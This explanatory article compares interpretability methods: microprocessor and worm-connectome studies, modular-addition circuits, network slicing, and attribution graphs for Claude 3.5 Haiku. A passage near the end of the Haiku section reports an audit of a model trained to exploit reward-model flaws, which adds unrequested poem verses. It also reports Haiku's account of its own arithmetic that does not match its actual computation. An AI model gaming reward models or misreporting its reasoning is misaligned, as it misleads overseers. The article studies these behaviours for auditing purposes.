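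Another group had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and used the images to work out how the transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

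Electrical engineers can describe what the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one number each) to a unit that adds them. This adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead a researcher toward this description.

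The researchers first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip by their pattern of connections. One of the resulting groups stores values between ticks of the chip's clock, two others mostly invert signals, and another controls when three registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These groups reflect real differences in function, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. They also look like different types of component, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

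Next, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. They counted a game as no longer working if the simulation never drew its first frame.

| Games lost when one transistor is disabled | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* gives the same figures as the paper for the transistors that no game needed and those that every game needed. The paper's four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.

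The transistors perform simple operations such as adding bits, and none is specific to a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 are specific to Donkey Kong. Presumably the three programs use somewhat different instructions as they start up, so a fault in a rarely used part of the chip stops only the program that needs it. Testing a different set of games would produce a different list of transistors.

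Neuroscientists also describe neurons by their tuning, meaning the stimulus that makes them most active. Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness. The paper shows five of these, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's activity change from one stage of a game to the next. Probes on neural networks can mislead in the same way, by finding activity that correlates with a feature but has no direct role in computing it.

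Statistics on groups of transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each region of the chip, they found rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic, but it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

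The most successful method was dimensionality reduction, which summarizes a large set of measurements with a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The method therefore found variables that matter to how the chip works, but Jonas and Kording recognized them with the help of a list of known signals, which no one has for a brain. Knowing that the chip has a clock also explains very little about how it adds or follows a program.

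### Replies to the microprocessor study

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much the result meant for their field. Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their response to the same situation and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. They evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski also objected that a chip can run any program, while a brain's software is not separate from its hardware.

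Artificial neural networks fall between the chip and the brain. They are nearly as predictable as the chip, but training determines their weights, and they can have redundant parts. They resemble brains on Sejnowski's last point, because a network's weights contain both its knowledge and its procedures. A study of the weights and activations therefore at least examines the parts where an explanation could be found. The 6502 reads the instructions that make Donkey Kong differ from Pitfall from a memory outside the chip, so a study of its transistors was unlikely to explain the games.

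Jonas and Kording didn't claim that the chip was beyond understanding. They thought the games were a poor choice of behavior because each one uses many of the chip's functions at once. They also thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The pair's version of dimensionality reduction assumed that the patterns add together, which isn't how transistors work, and it didn't search for modules within modules.

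In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster agrees that disabling parts one at a time would never explain the processor, but proposes an experiment that the study left out. A researcher could set the inputs of one transistor, observe its output and learn that it is a switch. Doing the same with a handful of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and larger groups would reveal an adder. Combined with the wiring, these results might produce the engineer's description.

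This could well work for the 6502. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers could try them all in a simulation. It is harder to find out which transistors make up the adder, and Benster concedes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules like these. He also describes an experiment on larval zebrafish in which destroying an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Researchers can set the activations of an artificial network as freely as the inputs of a simulated chip, but they also have to choose which activations to group together.

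### The roundworm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published a wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, after tracing the neurons through electron microscope images of very thin slices. The diagram wasn't quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few mapped neurons were typical of the rest.

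A complete wiring diagram shows which neurons touch and how many contacts they have, but it doesn't always show how strong a connection is, how fast it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The equivalent for an artificial network would be a list of connections with most of the weights missing.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a purple light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they triggered one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the other neurons in the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through neurons in between.

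The worm's wiring predicted some of these effects. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than those linked only through intermediate neurons. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with almost no wiring between them showed a strong one. Randi and colleagues also simulated the worm's nervous system from its wiring diagram, using standard assumptions about how neurons behave. The simulation predicted how strongly each neuron would respond less accurately than assuming the average response for every pair.

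They then adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection in the diagram to fit the measurements. The predictions improved but remained poor, which suggested that the worm also sends signals by other routes. Neurons can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells that the neurons don't touch. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that were not expected to respond based on the diagram. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way.

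The experiment was limited because the worms were immobilized and the genetic changes made them less active than normal. Even so, the RID result is strong evidence that a seemingly complete record of the worm's wiring left out part of the mechanism. An artificial network has no equivalent of drifting chemicals, because its weights and input determine every activation.

Simulations of the worm have improved since researchers began to use measured signals. A simulation that Randi and colleagues built from their own measurements predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did. Two later models cover parts of the problem, but neither reproduces a whole living worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons involved in moving forward and backward, and compares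 its responses with Randi and colleagues' data. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* relates groups of neurons that are active together to particular behaviors, but its model leaves out the drifting chemicals. Even a perfect simulation of a whole worm would put biologists roughly where Jonas and Kording started, because they would have every value but would still need to find the explanation.

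### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) got much further with a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are only 12,769 possible pairs. Recording every neuron's activation for every pair produces about 6.5 million numbers, slightly fewer than Llama's neurons produce for a single token.

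A list of these activations would look random to a reader, even if a single cosine generated them. Suppose that a neuron's activation follows a cosine with a frequency of 42, which completes 42 cycles as the first input runs from 0 to 112. For inputs 0 through 5, the values would be 1.00, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00 and 0.63. Nanda and colleagues found waves like this throughout the network by using a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into sines and cosines. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The network as a whole relied on only five frequencies.

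These waves are useful because numbers that wrap around fit on a circle. For addition modulo 5, we can place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Then 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This is the right answer, because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

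The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, then:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B
```

For 3 and 4, these give −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144 degrees. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score that depends on how close c is to this position. In the small example, the score is cos(2π(7 − c)/5):

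| Candidate c | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbors of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the numbers appear in a different order on each. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 1 on each, for a total of 5, while an answer off by one would score 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

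Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas of sines and cosines. The network's loss, the standard measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

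The account also explained a puzzling delay in the network's training. The network trained on only 30% of the possible questions and soon answered those perfectly. It failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it fairly suddenly learned to answer nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much it relied on them at each stage. They found that the circular method had developed gradually for thousands of passes before the results on new questions improved, which the network's answers alone would not have shown. The sudden improvement came as the network discarded its memorized answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since presented a theory of how training produces such waves in two-layer networks.

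This is close to the experiment that Jonas and Kording wished for, because the network performs only one arithmetic operation. The researchers could test every possible input, and they knew the task so well that it was natural to look for waves. People could now write a program by hand that adds in the same way, which is the test Lillicrap and Kording proposed for understanding a network. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say larger models will require automated methods.

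### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks don't all use the same method. They called the method described above the "clock" because it adds angles, as an hour hand does when it moves around a clock face. The trigonometric formulas require the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues made the attention weights constant, the trained network still gave the right answers, but apparently by working with the point halfway between the two inputs. They called this method the "pizza" because it divides the inside of the circle into slices.

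In the modulo 5 example, the point halfway between 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, the same direction as 144 degrees, which again leads to 2. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which its neurons can easily compute. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their halfway point is at 72 degrees, which doubles to 144. But the halfway point for 3 and 4 is 81% of the way from the center to the edge, while the one for 0 and 2 is only 31% of the way, so 0 + 2 produces a weaker score for the same answer.

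The pizza method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues could recognize the method from this weakness, because the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs. On each of three isolated circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

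They then trained networks with different amounts of normal attention. As the amount increased, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza to the clock, with wider networks switching at higher amounts. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. This variety seems more worrying than the difference between the clock and the pizza for anyone who hopes to explain one network and apply the explanation to all similar ones.

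McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that difference in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both methods are versions of one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency in the network narrows down the answer less precisely than a remainder does, by favoring answers that are close together on its circle, but several frequencies together identify one answer.

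Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs naturally at all. They studied a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouping the neurons by frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay on a flat disc, the shape produced by adding the two points as the pizza algorithm does.

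Specialists who have every weight of a tiny network still disagree about one of its central steps, and more than one explanation may fit the same numbers. They do agree about the waves and the circles, and that is enough to predict which answer the network will rank highest and which frequencies it needs.

Circles also appear outside small networks trained only on modular addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition circuit, found by Feucht and colleagues, that also uses several circles at once. For 8 + 6, the answer 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19 on a circle that repeats every 5 numbers, but at a different point from them on a circle that repeats every 20.

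Fourier analysis made Nanda's network readable because its waves suit addition, but other tasks may need different variables. An earlier team trained transformers on modular arithmetic that included multiplication, and found all the frequencies in use and no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the analysis to multiplication using discrete logarithms, which label each number with the exponent that produces it from a fixed base. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so these numbers get the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their labels, 3 and 2, to get 5, which wraps around to 1 because there are four labels. The answer is 2, the number labeled 1. This turns multiplication into addition on a circle, so a wave that looks irregular with the inputs in their usual order can become regular when they are sorted by label.

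## How do researchers trace the steps behind a single answer?

An execution trace usually contains far more than a programmer needs to find the source of one wrong value. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, keeps only the parts of a program that are relevant to a chosen value. In *Dynamic Program Slicing*, Agrawal and Horgan distinguish static slices, which contain every statement that might affect the value, from dynamic slices, which contain only the statements that did affect it on a particular input.

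Suppose a programmer wants to know why `animal` held "spider" on line 10 of the leg-counting program. Working backward, the programmer finds that line 9 stored the value, line 5 returned it, the test on line 4 led to line 5, and line 12 supplied the clue. Those four lines make up the dynamic slice. Line 1 also ran, but it isn't in the slice because the table of legs had no effect on `animal`. Line 6 didn't run this time, but it belongs to the static slice because another clue would have led there.

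The same procedure fails on a neural network because it keeps almost everything. In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain that nearly every neuron affects every output to some degree, whereas a line of code either affects a value or doesn't. Their tool, NNSlicer, therefore ranks neurons by how much they contribute. It first records each neuron's average activation over the training data, then runs one image through the network and subtracts the averages. Working backward from the output, it scores each connection by its weight and by how much its input and the neuron it feeds differ from their averages. It discards the smallest contributions and repeats the process one layer earlier.

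These slices helped detect images that had been subtly altered to fool the network. NNSlicer learned what slices normally look like for each type of object, and raised an alarm when an image's slice didn't fit the network's answer. On average, it caught all the altered images, and about 17% of its alarms were false. But the slices were sets of unlabeled neurons, so they didn't explain the network's reasoning to a person. NNSlicer also worked only on convolutional networks, a design used mostly for images, and took about nine minutes to compute the slice for one image on a network with 11 million weights. Later work such as *NeuSemSlice* (2024) uses slices mainly to maintain networks, for example by retraining only the most important neurons.

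### A readable substitute for the neurons

A slice would be easier to read if its parts had recognizable meanings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presents a method from Anthropic meant to provide them. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. The researchers applied the method to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024.

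They begin by replacing the neurons, since superposition gives each one several unrelated roles. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP. It receives the same input and tries to produce the same output, but it has many more artificial neurons and keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token. These artificial neurons are the features. (A sparse autoencoder, a related and older tool, breaks down the activations at one point in the network instead of imitating a step of the computation.) In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

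```
a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) × x(ℓ) )
ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) × a(1) + D(2→ℓ) × a(2) + ... + D(ℓ→ℓ) × a(ℓ)
```

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and E(ℓ) is a weight matrix with one row per feature. JumpReLU sets every entry of their product below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which gives a(ℓ), the list of feature activations. D(k→ℓ) contains the weights that turn the activations of layer k's features into contributions to layer ℓ. These contributions add up to ŷ(ℓ), the transcoder's estimate of the real MLP's output at layer ℓ.

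Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real output, plus a penalty for active features. A transcoder with more active features can match the MLPs' outputs better but is harder to read. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token. Its normalized error was 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. The best one for the smaller model had 10 million features, with 88 active on average, and an error of about 11.5%.

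A researcher has to label the transcoder's features by reading texts on which each one is strongly active and looking at the tokens it makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in late layers often promote one. The features in between tend to be more abstract and harder to label. Software can suggest labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found people's labels more reliable.

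### From a prompt to a graph

When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the resulting network chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grew as they passed through later ones.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors the network uses for rescaling at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

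Freezing the attention weights simplifies the arithmetic. A head's output becomes a fixed weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, so if a feature's activation doubles, its contribution through that head doubles too. The direct contribution of one feature to another is then a single number:

```
A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)
w(s→t) = sum over ℓ of  d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ) e(t)
```

In this formula, s is the source feature, t is the target feature, a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The vector d(s,ℓ) is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e(t) is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. J(ℓ) is a block of numbers that maps e(t) back to the source's position at layer ℓ through every route in the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The dot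 means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products. The sum covers every layer from the source's to the one just before the target's.

The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature (3 times 0.4), and −0.2 from an error term. The total is 3.0, so if the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active with a value of 3.0.

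This avoids part of the problem with removal experiments, in which the credit given to separate parts can add up to 200% or 0%. But an arrow in the graph still doesn't measure the effect of removing its source. Without "Texas", the total in the example would fall to 1.0, below the threshold, so "say Austin" would drop by the full 3.0 rather than the arrow's 2.0.

The complete graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the contributions and convert those entering each node into fractions that add up to 1. They then multiply the fractions along each path to measure its influence. If half the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", and 60% of the input to "say Austin" comes from "Texas", the path through "Texas"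 gives "Dallas" a 30% influence on "say Austin". If M is the table of all these fractions, the total influence over paths of every length is M + M² + M³ + ..., which a computer can calculate in one step as (I − M)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. They then keep the nodes with the most influence on the output.

The right amount of pruning is a matter of judgment. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the choices looked like this:

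| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes a reader can still see, rather than from error terms or deleted nodes.

Next, people group similar features by hand. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three contributed to the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one node. They tried automatic grouping, but no algorithm produced all the groups they needed. Because people choose the groups, two careful people could probably draw different diagrams from the same graph.

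The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. The researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features during a run, then check whether later features and the output change as expected from the diagram.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out the state first and then recall its capital. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

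The main path through the graph resembles the execution trace of the leg-counting program:

| Group of features | Main contributions from |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | "Dallas" |
| "say a capital" | "capital" |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" and "say a capital" |
| Output: "Austin" | "say Austin", with direct help from "Texas" and "say a capital" |

The intervention results mostly matched this account. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

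The team then built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of features for "California". They returned to the original prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result. Later parts of the network must have used the state as an intermediate value, much as line 10 of the program uses `animal`. The researchers also substituted places that aren't U.S. states, and some of these required a stronger intervention to change the answer.

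The real graph is more complicated than the table. Some "Dallas" features contribute directly to "Austin", so the model uses the shortcut as well as the two-step route. One of the features labeled "Texas" responds specifically to the state's law and government. Some features in the late layers suppress "Austin" when it is the likely next word, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

### Planned rhymes, sums and a hidden objective

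In another test, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the line's wording to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in place of those for the model's planned word, and the line ended with that new word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

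Haiku also uses an unexpected method to add 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for "about 92". A separate path works out the last digit, with a feature that recognizes a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The two paths combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

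The last-digit feature works like an entry in an addition table. The network needs such entries because it can't recognize a sum in one step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both pairs that add up to 5, it must also be active for at least one of the other two.

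The same feature appears in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

Interventions on the addition problem gave less consistent results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the second number's 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Other researchers have found that language models doing addition contain circular patterns similar to those in the small networks trained on modular addition. Ameisen and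 colleagues think their features describe much the same method in different terms, though some features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, don't fit neatly on a circle.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training data described flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit those flaws. For example, it often added an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing features related to the flaws reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The clearest of these features was active in all 100 test prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that layout. This is promising for audits, although the researchers knew about the objective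 before they looked for it.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgment about one model in early 2025, and the published examples are all successful cases. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention causes many of the failures. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But the graph leaves out the interesting step, where attention picks out that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". This step is missing because the method freezes the attention weights and doesn't explain how they were computed.

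The same thing happened when Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it skipped the step in which the model recognized 1945 as the right year. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these are crucial. Ameisen and colleagues suggest tracing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The number of pairs grows quickly, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs per head for every two positions.

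The error terms are a second gap. They contribute to other nodes but have no inputs and no human-readable meaning, so any path traced back to one ends there. For one example prompt, researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the 18-layer model's output back to the words of the prompt without reaching an error term. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

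Sometimes a step depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. As a result, "can't answer" doesn't appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers discovered its role by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The comparison worked because they already suspected that familiarity mattered. Without such a suspicion, researchers have few clues about which of a transcoder's millions of inactive features to check.

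The steps in a graph may also differ from the steps in the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer finds a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in the first layer that write to all later layers. The result is easier to read, but if the model builds up the signal in stages, the graph leaves those stages out. An execution trace of ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because it lists the steps the computer carried out.

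Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then measured how far the effects diverged. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially from layer to layer. Still, the influence of one feature on another in the graph was a good guide to what happened when the researchers removed the first feature from the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs seem better at identifying which features matter than at predicting exactly what a change will do several layers later.

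An attribution graph covers only one input, like a dynamic slice. The equivalent of a static slice would be a list of connections between features that holds for every prompt. Researchers can calculate such a list from the transcoder's weights, but it includes many strong connections that have no effect in practice because the features they link are never active at the same time. Giving more weight to features that are often active together filters out many of these connections, but it can also hide cases where one feature consistently switches another off. The approach worked best in a narrow area, two-digit addition, where most of the connections made sense.

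Finally, the graphs take a lot of human effort. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. At one minute per node, labeling 300 nodes would take five hours, not counting any work on the connections or the interventions. The labels can also be wrong. Even for addition problems, where the researchers could check all 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 99, they at first thought a feature for "6 plus 9" recognized any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be harder to catch with subjects like refusal, because nobody can list every case.

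### What a learned dictionary leaves out

A more basic criticism concerns the learned dictionaries of features. If researchers replace the activations at one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model becomes worse at predicting text. One estimate is that a model with a typical dictionary inserted performs like one trained with between a hundredth and a tenth of the computing power. The best result behind the estimate, about a tenth, came from OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

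Reports on dictionaries often make them look much better because they use a different scale, which compares inserting the dictionary with deleting the layer's activations. Suppose a model's loss is 2, deleting the activations raises it to 13, and inserting the dictionary raises it to 3. The dictionary has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%. But a language model is almost useless without one layer's activations, so even a poor dictionary can score well on this scale. The remaining rise from 2 to 3 can cancel the benefit of an enormous amount of training.

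The error terms in an attribution graph repair this damage by adding back the part that nobody can read. How much that matters depends on the question. Swapping Texas for California changed the real model's answer, which is good evidence regardless of what else the dictionary missed. Finding no sign of deception in a graph would be much weaker evidence that there was none, because the relevant step could be in the error terms.

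Better dictionaries reduce the problem. For the example prompt in which readers could trace 61% of the influence to the input, they could trace only 37% with separate transcoders for each layer, which had the same total of 10 million features. Adding features also helps, but with diminishing returns, and it makes each feature narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active for all of them. Several groups have proposed "Matryoshka" dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, which can contain both broad and narrow features.

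Some researchers doubt that any single dictionary can capture all the features a network uses. For example, a model might store 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One part of the model might respond to elephants and retrieve facts about them, while another responds to size, whether the text is about animals or houses. With a dictionary of animals, the first part looks simple, but the second has small connections to all 1,000 entries. If the entries are attributes instead, the second part looks simple, but the first has 50 connections. A dictionary with all 1,050 entries doesn't help, because an animal and its attributes describe the same activations, which would have to be divided between them.

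Critics of this example reply that the attributes are the real features and the animals are just common combinations of them. But the part of the network that recalls facts about elephants would still be hard to recognize in a graph made only of attributes. Researchers could instead break the weights into simple mechanisms, then identify features from what each mechanism reads and writes. It isn't clear how often real models mix descriptions this way.

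### Open tools, code and longer answers

At first, only Anthropic could make attribution graphs of its models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public weights and a website, Neuronpedia, where people can create, label and share graphs. Users can also change a feature's value and see how this affects the output. The first examples used Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have about two billion and one billion weights. Both are far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, but outsiders can repeat every step of the analysis on them, which they can't do with Haiku.

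Researchers have also begun using other methods to trace how models work through computer code. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models short Python programs whose result was a single digit. At each layer, they used a probe to test whether the digit could be read from the residual stream at the last token. They also copied that layer's activations into a second run, whose prompt asked for the result but left out the program, and let the remaining layers finish. This second test shows whether the model itself can turn those activations into the right answer.

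In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model built for programming, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. The gap ranged from 24% to 42% across the 16 models tested. So a readable answer in the middle of an activation record doesn't necessarily mean the model has finished computing it. The second test may overstate the gap, though, because in a normal run the later layers can still use information from the program.

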